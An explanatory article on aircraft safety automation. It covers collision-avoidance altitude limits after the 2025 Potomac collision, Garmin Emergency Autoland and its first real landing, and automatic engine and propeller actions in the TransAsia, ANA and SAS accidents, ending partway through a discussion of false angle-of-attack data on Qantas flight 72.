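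The original reason for the limits has partly disappeared. According to the NTSB, aircraft waiting to take off used to trigger resolution advisories in landing aircraft. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could ignore those aircraft, but nobody lowered the limits. Few pilots seem to know the limits. Of five PSA pilots whom investigators asked, only one knew the altitude at which resolution advisories stop.

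### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a PSA regional jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The collision happened at about 300 feet, far below the height at which TCAS stops issuing manoeuvre instructions to pilots.

The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision. The alert didn't give the traffic's location, so they had to look down at a display to find it. They were turning onto final approach at the time, which already demanded a lot of their attention. The helicopter had no TCAS. The controller told its crew to pass behind the jet 17 seconds before the collision, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked much of the message.

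TCAS worked as designed. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* observes that a resolution advisory could have given the jet's crew instructions for avoiding the helicopter if the altitude limits had not blocked it.

The alerting was only a contributing factor, though. The board's main finding was that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and relied too heavily on pilots to avoid each other by sight. A helicopter flying over the eastern shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The US Army's own investigation found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

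For the board, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter at least 100 times with each arrangement of equipment, varying the sensor errors. It counted near-collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Change | Reduction in near-collision risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa with resolution advisories down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
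| A draft helicopter version, ACAS Xr, with no change to the jet | More than 50% |

ACAS Xa on its own would not have given the crew a climb advisory, because its altitude limits are currently the same as TCAS's. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier. Most of the benefit therefore depends on lowering the limits as well as replacing the equipment.

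These reductions are probably higher than real crews would achieve. The simulated pilots followed every resolution advisory, responding to the first after 5 seconds and to later ones after 3 seconds. If a quarter of real pilots didn't comply and got no benefit, a 90% reduction would become about 68%. However, a pilot who hears "Climb" on approach can respond with a go-around, which every airline pilot practises.

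The simulations also covered only one encounter, so they can't show how often lower limits would produce needless advisories. On a route that allowed 75 feet of separation, TCAS with lower limits would have made jets abandon their landings even when everyone was flying as planned. The helicopter's transponder reported its altitude in steps of 100 feet, which is too coarse for measuring such a small gap. Lower limits therefore require airspace that keeps aircraft further apart. The FAA removed that section of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025.

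An automatic manoeuvre would go further than advice to the pilot and would be harder to justify at 300 feet. The aircraft is slow, has its landing gear and flaps out, and needs more thrust to climb, so there is less room for error if the system activates falsely. A spoken instruction to climb, with guidance on the flight director, would provide most of the benefit if crews complied.

### Earlier information from ADS-B In

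Another remedy is to tell pilots about the traffic sooner. Most aircraft in busy American airspace already broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second through ADS-B Out, and ADS-B In equipment receives these broadcasts. The NTSB calculated that ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, with the message "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", and again at 35 seconds. The helicopter wasn't transmitting ADS-B Out, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar.

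With 59 seconds left, a crew has time to look, ask the controller and decide, so advice suits this stage better than an automatic manoeuvre. Field trials found that a traffic alert made a pilot's search about eight times as effective. But ADS-B In doesn't give instructions or coordinate the two aircraft. If the crew still can't find the traffic when 20 seconds remain, they need a resolution advisory.

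### The legislation

Airlines have had little reason to replace TCAS. The standards for ACAS Xa were ready in 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment they couldn't certify in Europe. No airliner was using ACAS Xa when the board reported in January 2026. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers can keep producing the existing ones indefinitely.

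Congress has considered two bills since the collision. The Senate's ROTOR Act would have required ADS-B In directly. It failed in the House of Representatives by one vote in February 2026, after the Pentagon withdrew its support, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill*. In April, the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act (H.R. 7613), by 396 votes to 10.

An early draft of the House bill asked the FAA only to evaluate whether lowering the altitude limits was feasible, and the NTSB objected that this did not fully implement its recommendation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), the version put to the House in April, gives the FAA 180 days to evaluate the benefits and hazards of lowering them, including false and misleading alerts. If the FAA finds that lower limits are safe, it must later work to change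 the standard.

The bill would also make airlines replace TCAS with ACAS Xa. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to H.R. 7613, the Airspace Location and Enhanced Risk Transparency Act* sets the deadline at the end of 2031, or the end of 2033 for upgrades that a revised standard requires. The FAA could extend either deadline by up to two years. Victims' families objected that the technology isn't ready for the market and that airlines would ask for waivers. Their concern is reasonable, since airlines can't meet the deadline if the equipment isn't on sale.

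On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle on the civil provisions. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that aircraft required to have ADS-B Out would also need ADS-B In, but the rules for military aircraft were still in dispute. The compromise had no text yet, according to AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*, so it was unclear whether the House's provisions on ACAS Xa and altitude limits would survive. If they do, and the FAA uses its full extension, some airliners could fly without lower limits until the end of 2035.

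## Automatic descent and landing when the pilot does not respond

Auto GCAS has saved an unconscious F-16 pilot without having to detect that he was unconscious, because any pilot about to hit the ground needs the same pull-up. But an aircraft cruising on autopilot can fly normally for hours after its only pilot has passed out. The automation can't detect the problem from the flight path, so it has to infer from the pilot's lack of response that nobody can approve its actions.

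When an aircraft loses cabin pressure, the automation needs to infer quickly that an unresponsive pilot is incapacitated. At 35,000 feet, a person without extra oxygen can act sensibly for only about 30 to 60 seconds. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus for Athens with its pressurisation set to manual, so the cabin pressure dropped as the aircraft climbed. The crew apparently mistook the warning horn for another alarm with the same sound, and kept climbing until they passed out. The autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing all 121 people aboard.

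The Helios aircraft remained flyable for more than two hours after its pilots stopped responding, plenty of time for an automatic landing. In a similar accident in 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew. That accident directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland, according to the aviation news site The Air Current.

### Automatic emergency descent

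The first step after a loss of pressure is to descend to thicker air, which lowers the cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin). Manufacturers have automated this descent in different ways. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, describes the Dassault and Airbus versions, and King Air Magazine (2023) describes Garmin's.

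| Aircraft | What starts the descent | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Dassault Falcon jets | Autopilot on, above 30,000 feet, cabin altitude of at least 9,700 feet | Turns 90° left and descends to 15,000 feet |
| Airbus A350 | Loss of pressure, then no reaction from the crew within 15 seconds of the alert | Descends to 10,000 feet, or higher over mountains, on its current heading or about 3 nautical miles to the right of its route |
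| King Air with Garmin avionics | Above 20,000 feet, cabin altitude above 12,500 feet | Turns 90° left, reduces power and descends to 15,000 feet |

Garmin's descent mode also needs the autopilot to be on (Twin & Turbine, 2023), so it doesn't protect a pilot who passes out while flying by hand.

Airbus gives the crew 15 seconds to cancel the descent before it begins. The other two systems appear to start immediately, so the pilot can only override the descent once it is under way. Either arrangement seems reasonable because, although a needless descent wastes fuel and may disrupt traffic below, an alert pilot can stop it and climb again.

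### How Autoland infers that nobody is flying

Landing is a much bigger step than descending, so Garmin's system looks for more evidence first. CAA's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the British regulator, and the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describe four ways for it to start:

- Anyone aboard presses a marked button.
- The aircraft completes an emergency descent and the pilot still doesn't respond.
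- The aircraft flies erratically, the automation levels it, and the pilot doesn't respond.
- The pilot doesn't touch the avionics for a long time.

If nobody uses a Garmin control on the King Air for 20 minutes, the inactivity trigger begins by displaying a message. If the pilot does not respond within another minute, the message turns amber and a chime sounds. After 30 more seconds, the message turns red, the chime sounds again, and the Autoland sequence begins.

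Repeated prompts help because a healthy pilot is unlikely to miss all of them. Suppose that on 10 million flights, 100 pilots pass out in the cruise and 100,000 healthy pilots happen to touch nothing for 20 minutes. Suppose also that each message gets a response from 95% of the healthy pilots who haven't yet responded. (These figures are invented.)

| Stage | Incapacitated pilots | Healthy pilots still silent | Chance that a silent pilot is incapacitated |
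|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first message | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| After the amber message | 100 | 250 | 29% |
| After the red message | 100 | About 13 | 89% |

The calculation is too optimistic if a single cause makes a pilot miss every message. If another 100 healthy pilots had taken off their headsets and turned around to talk to passengers, the final figure would fall to about 47%.

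Waiting more than 20 minutes is acceptable if the pilot has a heart attack in the cruise, provided that the autopilot is on and there is enough fuel. The same wait would be much too long after a loss of pressure. But a loss of pressure is itself strong evidence that the pilot may be in trouble, so the automation can act after a shorter silence.

Autoland then waits again before it takes control, so that the pilot can cancel. According to the CAA, this delay lasts up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and 2 minutes after an automatic activation, depending on the aircraft. This veto window is long compared with the time a pilot has to respond to a terrain or collision warning. The pilot can also override Autoland at any point in the flight by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot button on the panel.

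### What a mistaken inference costs

If the automation wrongly treats a healthy pilot as incapacitated, the pilot usually only has to press a button to cancel it. IFATCA reports that in September 2024 an unidentified object hit a Cirrus Vision Jet near Austin, Texas. The jet's Autoland activated twice, for 10 seconds each time, and the pilot landed the aircraft himself. A false activation that nobody cancels is more serious because the aircraft leaves its cleared route and lands on a runway that other aircraft may be using.

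The opposite mistake, treating an incapacitated pilot as healthy, can lead to another accident like Helios. A pilot who presses a key is awake but may not be fit to fly. The Helios captain was still talking to his company's engineers by radio shortly before he passed out. A confused pilot might acknowledge every prompt or cancel a necessary landing. An automatic descent partly covers this case because low cabin pressure triggers it, and descending may restore the pilot's judgment.

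### From takeover to the runway

Once Autoland has control, it works through these steps:

1. It sets the transponder to the emergency code and broadcasts a mayday on the pilot's last frequency and on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency.
2. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, to give controllers time to move other aircraft.
3. It selects an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining range if that is less. The factors include weather, wind and runway length.
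4. It announces "pilot incapacitation", the airport, the runway and the time to landing, then turns towards the airport.
5. Within 12 nautical miles, it switches to the airport's own frequency and repeats its message every 90 seconds. If it is too high, it circles down.
6. It flies an approach using satellite navigation, lowers the flaps and landing gear, and times the flare with a radio altimeter.
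7. It brakes to a stop on the runway and, on some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Passengers get spoken and on-screen instructions and can talk to controllers by pressing a button. Autoland favours airports with a control tower, but the CAA considers the system unlikely to choose one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year.

The system can't detect other aircraft, and it won't abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. Older software may also select a closed runway. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight ahead until the signal returns. IFATCA believes Autoland can follow TCAS advisories, but the CAA and the FAA indicate that it can't. If the two agencies are right, an airliner on a collision course with the aircraft has to do all the avoiding, and the airliner's own TCAS advisory may reverse during the maneuver.

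### The first real landing

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, took off from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots immediately put on oxygen masks, according to a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically.

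The pilots were conscious and could have cancelled the system, but they left it on and monitored it. Buffalo River said they did so because of cloud, mountains, ice, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. The company maintained that the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* shows the aircraft turning north-east and descending to 18,000 feet. Autoland had selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. A synthetic voice on the tower frequency reported "pilot incapacitation" and said the aircraft would land on runway 30R in 19 minutes.

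One of the King Air's pilots was speaking on the emergency frequency, but the tower controller heard nothing from the crew and treated the plane as an aircraft without a radio. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot flying nearby, told AIN that he heard someone who seemed to be wearing an oxygen mask report the loss of pressure. The Air Current reports that another pilot recorded the crew explaining that they could use only the emergency frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change frequencies.

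The controller kept other aircraft away and cleared the King Air to land on any runway. It circled down south-east of the airport and landed at about 2:20 p.m., roughly 36 minutes after take-off. Arriving firefighters met two people who had walked off the aircraft while its propellers were still turning. Nobody needed treatment. The tower told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes.

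Buffalo River called the reports of incapacitation incorrect and blamed them entirely on the automated messages. The system had detected a loss of pressure and no cancellation by the pilots, but it broadcast that they were incapacitated. "No response from pilot" would have been more accurate. Garmin could also add a button that lets the crew signal "we are conscious, continue the landing" and gives them their radios back.

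Garmin at first confirmed only the activation and the successful landing. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that Garmin later said the system had performed as expected and the company was learning from the event. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* quotes an early FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the agency was investigating. Neither the FAA nor the NTSB seems to have published findings yet.

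### Why conscious pilots change the calculation

During Autoland's certification, Garmin and the FAA had assumed that nobody aboard could fly. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that once a flight has lost its crew, it is unlikely to end well. Regulators therefore accepted a lower standard of reliability than they require for automatic landing systems on airliners, which must have two or three sets of critical equipment. The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, though the FAA says a partially incapacitated pilot may use it.

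Suppose Autoland lands safely 99% of the time, and a conscious crew with the same problem would do so 99.9% of the time. If the crew have passed out, Autoland reduces the chance of a crash from nearly 100% to 1%. If they are conscious but leave it on and never intervene, it raises that chance from 0.1% to 1%. They would have to catch nine out of ten of its failures to get back to 0.1%.

To catch a failure, pilots need to know what the system can't do. The King Air's manual supplement describes Autoland only in general terms and doesn't mention that it can't abandon a landing. A crew who saw a vehicle on the runway might wait for the aircraft to climb away until it was too late to do so themselves. The Colorado crew may still have been right to leave Autoland on, since high workload and uncertainty about their own condition would have made flying by hand riskier than usual.

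The Colorado landing shows that Autoland can work outside a test programme, on a retrofitted aircraft in bad weather. It also shows that conscious pilots will sometimes leave it on, which Garmin had not given much thought. But a single success is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so most of the evidence for Autoland's reliability still comes from testing. It is also not clear that Autoland prevented an accident, because the pilots could probably have landed the aircraft themselves.

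More landings may follow as the fleet grows. The CAA counted just over 800 aircraft with Autoland in mid-2024. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports more than 2,500 by October 2026, including nearly 250 retrofits, across more than 15 models. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded real-world activation, a count that must exclude the brief ones near Austin.

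### Air traffic controllers' concerns

Controllers have to clear a path for an aircraft that won't follow instructions. IFATCA supports these systems because they are likely to save lives, but objects to each manufacturer designing its own. For example, after a loss of pressure, a Falcon turns left, while an A350 may move to the right of its route. Over the North Atlantic, pilots are supposed to descend midway between two of the organised tracks, but an automatic 90° turn doesn't follow that procedure.

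No international standard defines how an aircraft should announce that it is flying itself. Until it nears the airport, Autoland broadcasts mostly on the emergency frequency, which many controllers can't hear. IFATCA wants common behaviour, standard messages and training, and argues that controllers shouldn't be liable for a loss of separation caused by a system they were never taught about. This seems fair, especially since the Colorado controller had to work out the situation from a synthetic voice that gave wrong information about the crew.

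European researchers are testing how controllers would handle an airliner in this state. In simulations for SOLO, a project led by Airbus, the German air traffic service tried closing the runway to other traffic when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles away, and a Spanish research centre suggested closing it at 50. At an average of 200 knots, the runway would close about 7 or 15 minutes before the landing. IFATCA warns that the simulations were unrealistically smooth and that real workloads would be higher.

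### One pilot in the cruise

Some manufacturers and airlines want to let one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, an arrangement called extended minimum crew operations. Airlines could then fly some long routes with fewer relief pilots. At present, if one pilot collapses, the other normally sees it and takes over. If the other pilot were asleep, the automation would have to detect the collapse, keep the aircraft safe and wake them. An airliner with only one pilot aboard would also have to land itself if that pilot collapsed.

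The pilots' associations doubt that automation can reliably detect when a pilot is incapacitated. ALPA's *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025), a press release from the largest airline pilots' union, cites a medical paper which found that current technology can't do this. The paper also found no proven way to monitor a lone pilot's alertness and no data to predict how reduced crews would affect fatigue, which is a particular concern between 2 and 6 a.m. The resting pilot could also have to return to work when the other pilot needs the toilet.

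ALPA also quotes the European regulator, EASA, which studied the idea and concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate the same level of safety as with two pilots. ALPA itself goes further, claiming that flying with one pilot is unsafe in any phase of flight. ALPA has jobs to protect, but its point about detection is strong. Suppose that each pilot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing during the cruise, and that the two risks are independent. Both pilots then collapse on 1 flight in 10 billion. If one pilot is asleep and the automation misses a tenth of the other pilot's collapses, 1 flight in a million has nobody fit at the controls until somebody else notices.

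When the cabin loses pressure, thin air can disable both pilots at once, as it did on the Helios flight, so the assumption that pilots become incapacitated independently does not hold. An automatic descent would therefore also protect airliners with two pilots, and airlines could adopt it without reducing their crews.

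## Automatic engine and propeller actions that are hard to undo

A mistaken engine shutdown is much harder to reverse than a mistaken emergency descent, which an alert pilot can stop before climbing again. After a shutdown, the pilot has to turn the fuel back on, and the engine then has to light and speed up before it produces useful thrust. A damaged engine may not restart at all. A brief nose-down command, by contrast, stops doing harm almost as soon as the pilot overcomes it, if the aircraft still has enough height.

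In February 2015, the crew of TransAsia flight 235, an ATR 72 turboprop, shut down a working engine shortly after leaving Taipei. They tried to restart it at about 575 feet. The Aviation Safety Council's *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016), the official Taiwanese investigation, records that 14 seconds later the engine's core had reached only half speed. The aircraft was then below 100 feet, and it crashed almost immediately.

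### Confirming a shutdown

Because a shutdown is hard to undo, airline crews normally confirm it with each other first. One pilot touches the fuel control for the failed engine and names it. The first pilot cuts off the fuel only after the other has checked the control against the engine instruments and agreed. They do the same before pulling a fire handle, which isolates the engine and prepares its fire extinguisher. Airlines commonly tell crews to wait until at least 400 feet above the ground before starting these steps, so that the pilot flying can first get the aircraft climbing steadily. Crews can usually wait because an airliner must be able to climb with one engine failed.

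Crews sometimes confuse engines. The Aviation Safety Council cites a 1998 industry review of accidents and serious incidents in which crews mishandled a fault in one engine. In half of the turboprop cases classed as crew shutdowns, the crew had shut down the wrong engine. Half of those mistakes happened on training flights, and the review left out the many shutdowns that crews handled correctly, so the error is much rarer in ordinary service.

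The US Army studied the same error in twin-engine helicopters. In a simulator, 15% of 47 participants responded incorrectly to an engine emergency. A quarter of those errors, or about two cases, ended with both engines losing power and a simulated fatal crash. The most common difficulty was the initial diagnosis, which a second pilot can check if the first one waits. But the procedure does not physically stop a pilot from moving the wrong lever before the other has answered.

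### Automatic feathering

Feathering a propeller, which means turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag, is an exception to the rule that the crew should confirm first. When a turboprop's engine fails, the oncoming air can keep turning the propeller, which then produces a lot of drag on one side of the aircraft. Soon after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and low, this drag can make it turn, roll and lose speed within seconds.

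The ATR 72 does this with its automatic take-off power control system. Sensors on each engine measure torque, the turning force delivered to the propeller. The system arms only when four conditions are met together:

- The crew has set the power selector to take-off.
- The crew has pressed the system's button.
- Both engines are producing more than 46.2% torque.
- Both power levers are beyond 49 degrees.

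If one engine's torque then drops below 18.5%, the system increases the other engine's power and, after 2.15 seconds, feathers the weak engine's propeller. An interlock prevents it from feathering the second propeller. The engine display shows which engine has gained power and which propeller has feathered, and brings up the engine flame-out procedure. The crew can cancel the sequence by changing the selector, switching the system off or pulling both power levers back below 49 degrees.

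A false activation leaves the crew with roughly the same problem as a real engine failure, which they have trained for. Suppose that an engine fails on 100 out of 10 million take-offs, and that crews crash in 10% of those cases without automatic feathering but in only 2% with it. Suppose the system also feathers a healthy engine's propeller on 20 take-offs, and crews crash in 2% of those cases too. Automatic feathering then reduces the expected number of crashes from 10 to 2.4. With these invented figures, it would prevent more crashes than it caused unless false activations were at least four times as common as real failures. Without the interlock, the calculation could change completely, because the system could feather both propellers and leave the aircraft with no thrust.

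However, crews also lose control for reasons other than propeller drag. The 1998 review examined 26 turboprop accidents and incidents in which the crew lost control during take-off, and the aircraft had automatic feathering fitted and armed in at least 15 of them. One possible reason is that pilots who trained on aircraft without the system concentrate on the propeller when they should be watching their speed. The review gives little indication of how many crashes automatic feathering prevents, because it did not count the take-offs the system saved.

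### TransAsia flight 235

Flight 235 was climbing through about 1,200 feet when the system increased the power of engine 1 and feathered the propeller of engine 2, which had not failed. The investigators concluded that damaged solder joints in engine 2's autofeather unit had probably interrupted the torque signal, and that the system treated the interruption as a loss of power.

About five seconds after the warning, the captain said he would pull back engine 1. The other pilot replied, "wait a second cross check", but the lever had already moved. The other pilot later read the display correctly and confirmed a flame-out on engine 2. The captain answered "okay" and left engine 1 at reduced power. The aircraft slowed, and the stall warning sounded. Forty-six seconds after the first warning, the captain cut off the fuel to engine 1.

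The crew took another 43 seconds to realise they had lost thrust on both sides. The aircraft stalled during the restart, hit a taxi on an overpass and crashed into the Keelung River, killing 43 of the 58 people aboard.

The automatic action was easier to undo than the captain's. About six seconds before the recordings ended, the lever for engine 2 moved back below 49 degrees. With the engine 1 lever already below that point, the system disarmed and the engine 2 propeller began to unfeather. The crew could have cancelled the feathering more than a minute earlier, but the display showed a flame-out, so they had little reason to think engine 2 was still usable.

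The automation started the emergency, but it led to a crash because the crew shut down the engine that was still producing thrust. The Aviation Safety Council found that they could have prevented the accident by stabilising the flight path and following the flame-out procedure for engine 2, neither of which required them to diagnose the false signal. In training, the captain had shown weaknesses in handling engine failures, which the airline had not effectively addressed.

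*Spurious Autofeather* (Lacagnina, 2017) describes such activations as rare, but a faulty autofeather unit had also feathered a propeller on another TransAsia ATR 72 in 2011. That crew landed safely. The engine manufacturer had treated the fault mainly as a problem of ageing and recommended an inspection at 12,000 flight hours, but the unit on flight 235 failed after about 1,600 hours.

### Cutting fuel to an engine stuck at high power

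On some Boeing airliners, the automation can also shut down an engine without waiting for the pilot. The 787's version, called Thrust Control Malfunction Accommodation, responds to an engine that stays at high power after the pilot has moved the thrust lever to idle. If this happens during landing, one engine pushes the aircraft forwards while the other is idling or slowing it down, and the aircraft can swing off the runway before the crew works out which engine to shut down.

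Each engine's electronic controller compares the lever position with the engine's measured speed, and cuts off the fuel if the aircraft is on the ground, the lever is at idle and the engine does not slow down as it should. The restriction to the ground matters because a needless shutdown does much less harm once the aircraft has landed and no longer needs thrust to stay in the air. In a pilots' forum discussion between the pseudonymous users Smdts, tdracer and punkalouver (2019), tdracer explains that the system shuts down only the affected engine. Boeing avoids sharing this information between engines, so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the other.

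On 17 January 2019, both engines of an All Nippon Airways 787 stopped after it landed at Osaka with 118 people aboard. AVweb's *Engines Quit On Landing 787* reports that they stopped just after the crew selected reverse thrust, which directs thrust forwards to slow the aircraft. The 787 rolled to a stop about 8,000 feet along the runway, and FLYING reports that a vehicle towed it to the gate about 40 minutes later.

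Aviation Week's *ANA finds no engine failure in 787-8 dual shutdown* reports that the airline concluded the engines had not failed. A false activation of the protection probably shut them down. A post in the forum thread *ANA 787 Engines shutdown during landing* quotes a news account of a Boeing bulletin. The bulletin warned that selecting full reverse too quickly, before the aircraft had fully changed to ground mode, could trigger the protection. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't prove what happened at Osaka.

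If the explanation is correct, each controller shut down only its own engine, as Boeing intended, but the same pilot action triggered both. Keeping the engines separate protects against a fault in one controller, but not against an input that reaches both. An interlock like the ATR's could stop the second shutdown, but the controllers would have to share information, which could let a fault spread between them. The interlock would also block a needed shutdown if both engines really were stuck at high power. At Osaka the aircraft was already on the runway, so the main consequence was a delay.

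### Scandinavian Airlines flight 751

Automation can also destroy an engine by increasing its power. On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off as the aircraft lifted, and both rear-mounted engines sucked in some of it. This damaged their fans and disturbed the airflow, and 25 seconds into the flight the right engine began to surge.

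In a surge, the air inside the engine suddenly reverses direction, with a bang and a jolt. Reducing power usually stops the surging, while adding power makes it worse. The aircraft had a function, later named Automatic Thrust Restoration, that added power.

FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* explains that many airlines cut thrust sharply after take-off to reduce noise. If an engine then failed, the remaining thrust might be too low to keep the aircraft climbing, so an automatic function restored thrust without adding to the crew's work. It armed above 350 feet if the flight director was in take-off mode and both engines were below go-around thrust. It activated when the engines differed by at least 0.25 in pressure ratio, a measure of thrust, and by at least 7% in fan speed.

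The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4%, so the automation responded as though the right engine had failed. It began to advance both throttles, because the autothrottle could only move them together. The designers had assumed that advancing a failed engine's throttle would do no harm, and had not foreseen that both engines might be damaged.

The automation had already pushed the right throttle forwards by about 7% of its travel, so when the captain pulled it back by about 10%, it ended up only about 3% below its original position. When he let go, it started moving forwards again. The left engine began to surge 64 seconds into the flight, and 14 seconds later both engines had failed. The captain's main displays stopped working soon afterwards. He glided the aircraft into a field, where it broke into three pieces. All 129 people aboard survived.

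The Swedish Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993) attributes the accident to inadequate procedures for removing clear ice. It lists the thrust function and the pilots' lack of training on surges as contributory causes. The board found that the right engine would probably have stopped surging if its power had dropped far enough, and that the left would probably never have surged if it had stayed at its original thrust. The aircraft could then have returned to land.

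Nobody at the airline knew about the function. Scandinavian did not use the noise procedure, but the manufacturer had fitted the function as standard and described it in the manuals under headings about noise and flight-director modes. The function had no warning light of its own. To notice it, the pilots had to see a changed abbreviation, a different lit button or the throttles creeping forwards, while the aircraft shook and they tried to read the engine instruments. They could have switched off the autothrottle at any time, but they did not know there was anything to override.

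Confirmation was also a poor fit for this emergency. After a 1989 crash at Kegworth, in England, where a crew had shut down the wrong engine, instructors had told pilots not to act hastily, which was good advice for most engine faults. But in a simulator trial, just reaching the first action on the surge checklist took roughly as long as both engines had taken to break up.

In its *Recommendations*, the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation asked for a way to deactivate the function and for pilots to memorise the first actions for a surge. The FAA required a new flight manual procedure in which pilots disconnect the autothrottle, reduce thrust on the surging engine and shut it down if the surging continues. Pilots regain control of the throttle this way only if they recognise the surge and remember the steps in well under a minute.

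### Narrow arming, one engine and a visible announcement

These cases support the design rule that automatic engine systems should be armed only when the hazard needs an immediate response, should act on only one engine, and should clearly announce what they have done.

The MD-81's thrust function broke all three parts. It could arm even on flights that made no noise cutback, because the normal take-off setting was usually slightly below go-around thrust. If it had armed only after a cutback, it would not have acted on flight 751. *Automatic thrust restoration system* (Jackson and Virnig, 1987), a Boeing patent application, describes a system that restores thrust only to the working engines. That would have been safer for the right engine, but it might still have pushed the damaged left engine into a surge, because acting on one engine is safe only if the automation has correctly identified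 it as healthy.

The ATR's system followed the rule much more closely, but flight 235 still crashed. The system was armed for take-off, feathered only one propeller and correctly displayed which side it was on. However, it could not distinguish a lost torque signal from a lost engine. Each engine had a second torque sensor, which sent its signal to the engine's electronic control by a separate route. Requiring both signals to drop before the system acted would probably have prevented the false activation, but a fault in either circuit could then have blocked a necessary one.

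Four seconds into Flight 235's take-off run, the other pilot pointed out that the system had not armed. The aircraft was moving at only 37 knots, so stopping would have been easy, but the captain decided to continue. The arming light came on seven seconds later. TransAsia had no clear written policy requiring crews to stop in this situation. Three weeks after the crash, Taiwan's regulator ordered operators to adopt a procedure requiring crews to reject the take-off if the system fails to arm or arms intermittently.

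## Automatic action on false sensor data

The ATR's automatic feathering system treated an interrupted signal as an engine failure. False data can trigger automatic flight controls in the same way, and the result can be worse because they can put an otherwise sound aircraft into a dive within seconds. Several of the most serious cases involved false readings of the angle of attack, which airliners measure with vanes that ice or a bird can disable.

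### From a bad reading to a dangerous command

Each vane turns with the airflow. A sensor converts the vane's position into an electrical signal, and a data unit corrects the signal and sends an angle to the flight control computers. If the angle is above a limit, the computers move surfaces on the tail to lower the nose. The vane can freeze, the data unit can send the wrong number, or a computer can corrupt a correct one. Designers have six main defences against such errors.

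| Defence | How it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Several sensors | A correct reading is still available if one sensor fails | One cause can disable several sensors |
| Voting | The computers compare the readings and ignore one that differs from the rest | Two false readings can agree |
| Plausibility checks | The computers reject a reading that conflicts with physics or with other measurements | A false reading can be plausible |
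| Limits on control movement | One false command can't move a surface very far | Several small commands can add up |
| Limits on repetition | The automation can't keep repeating a false command | One command may already be too much |
| Pilot override | The pilot can stop the action | The pilot may respond late or not know how |

A plausibility check can work even with one angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft in the terrain pull-up example was flying at 250 knots, and at that speed its wing would produce about 2.8 g near the stall. If the sensor indicated a stall while the motion sensors measured only 1 g, either the angle reading or the speed reading must be wrong, and the automation shouldn't push the nose down.

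### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on a flight from Singapore to Perth with 315 people aboard. Its three data units each supplied an angle of attack. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, Western Australia, 7 October 2008* (2011), explains that the flight control computers compared all three angles but normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

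This filter worked well against a single spike (a brief false value), but not against a second spike 1.2 seconds later. For example, it could fail if the true angle was 2° and both spikes read 50°.

| Time | Angle from unit 1 | Angle the computers use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50° (first spike) | 2° (stored value) |
| Between the spikes | 2° | 2° (stored value) |
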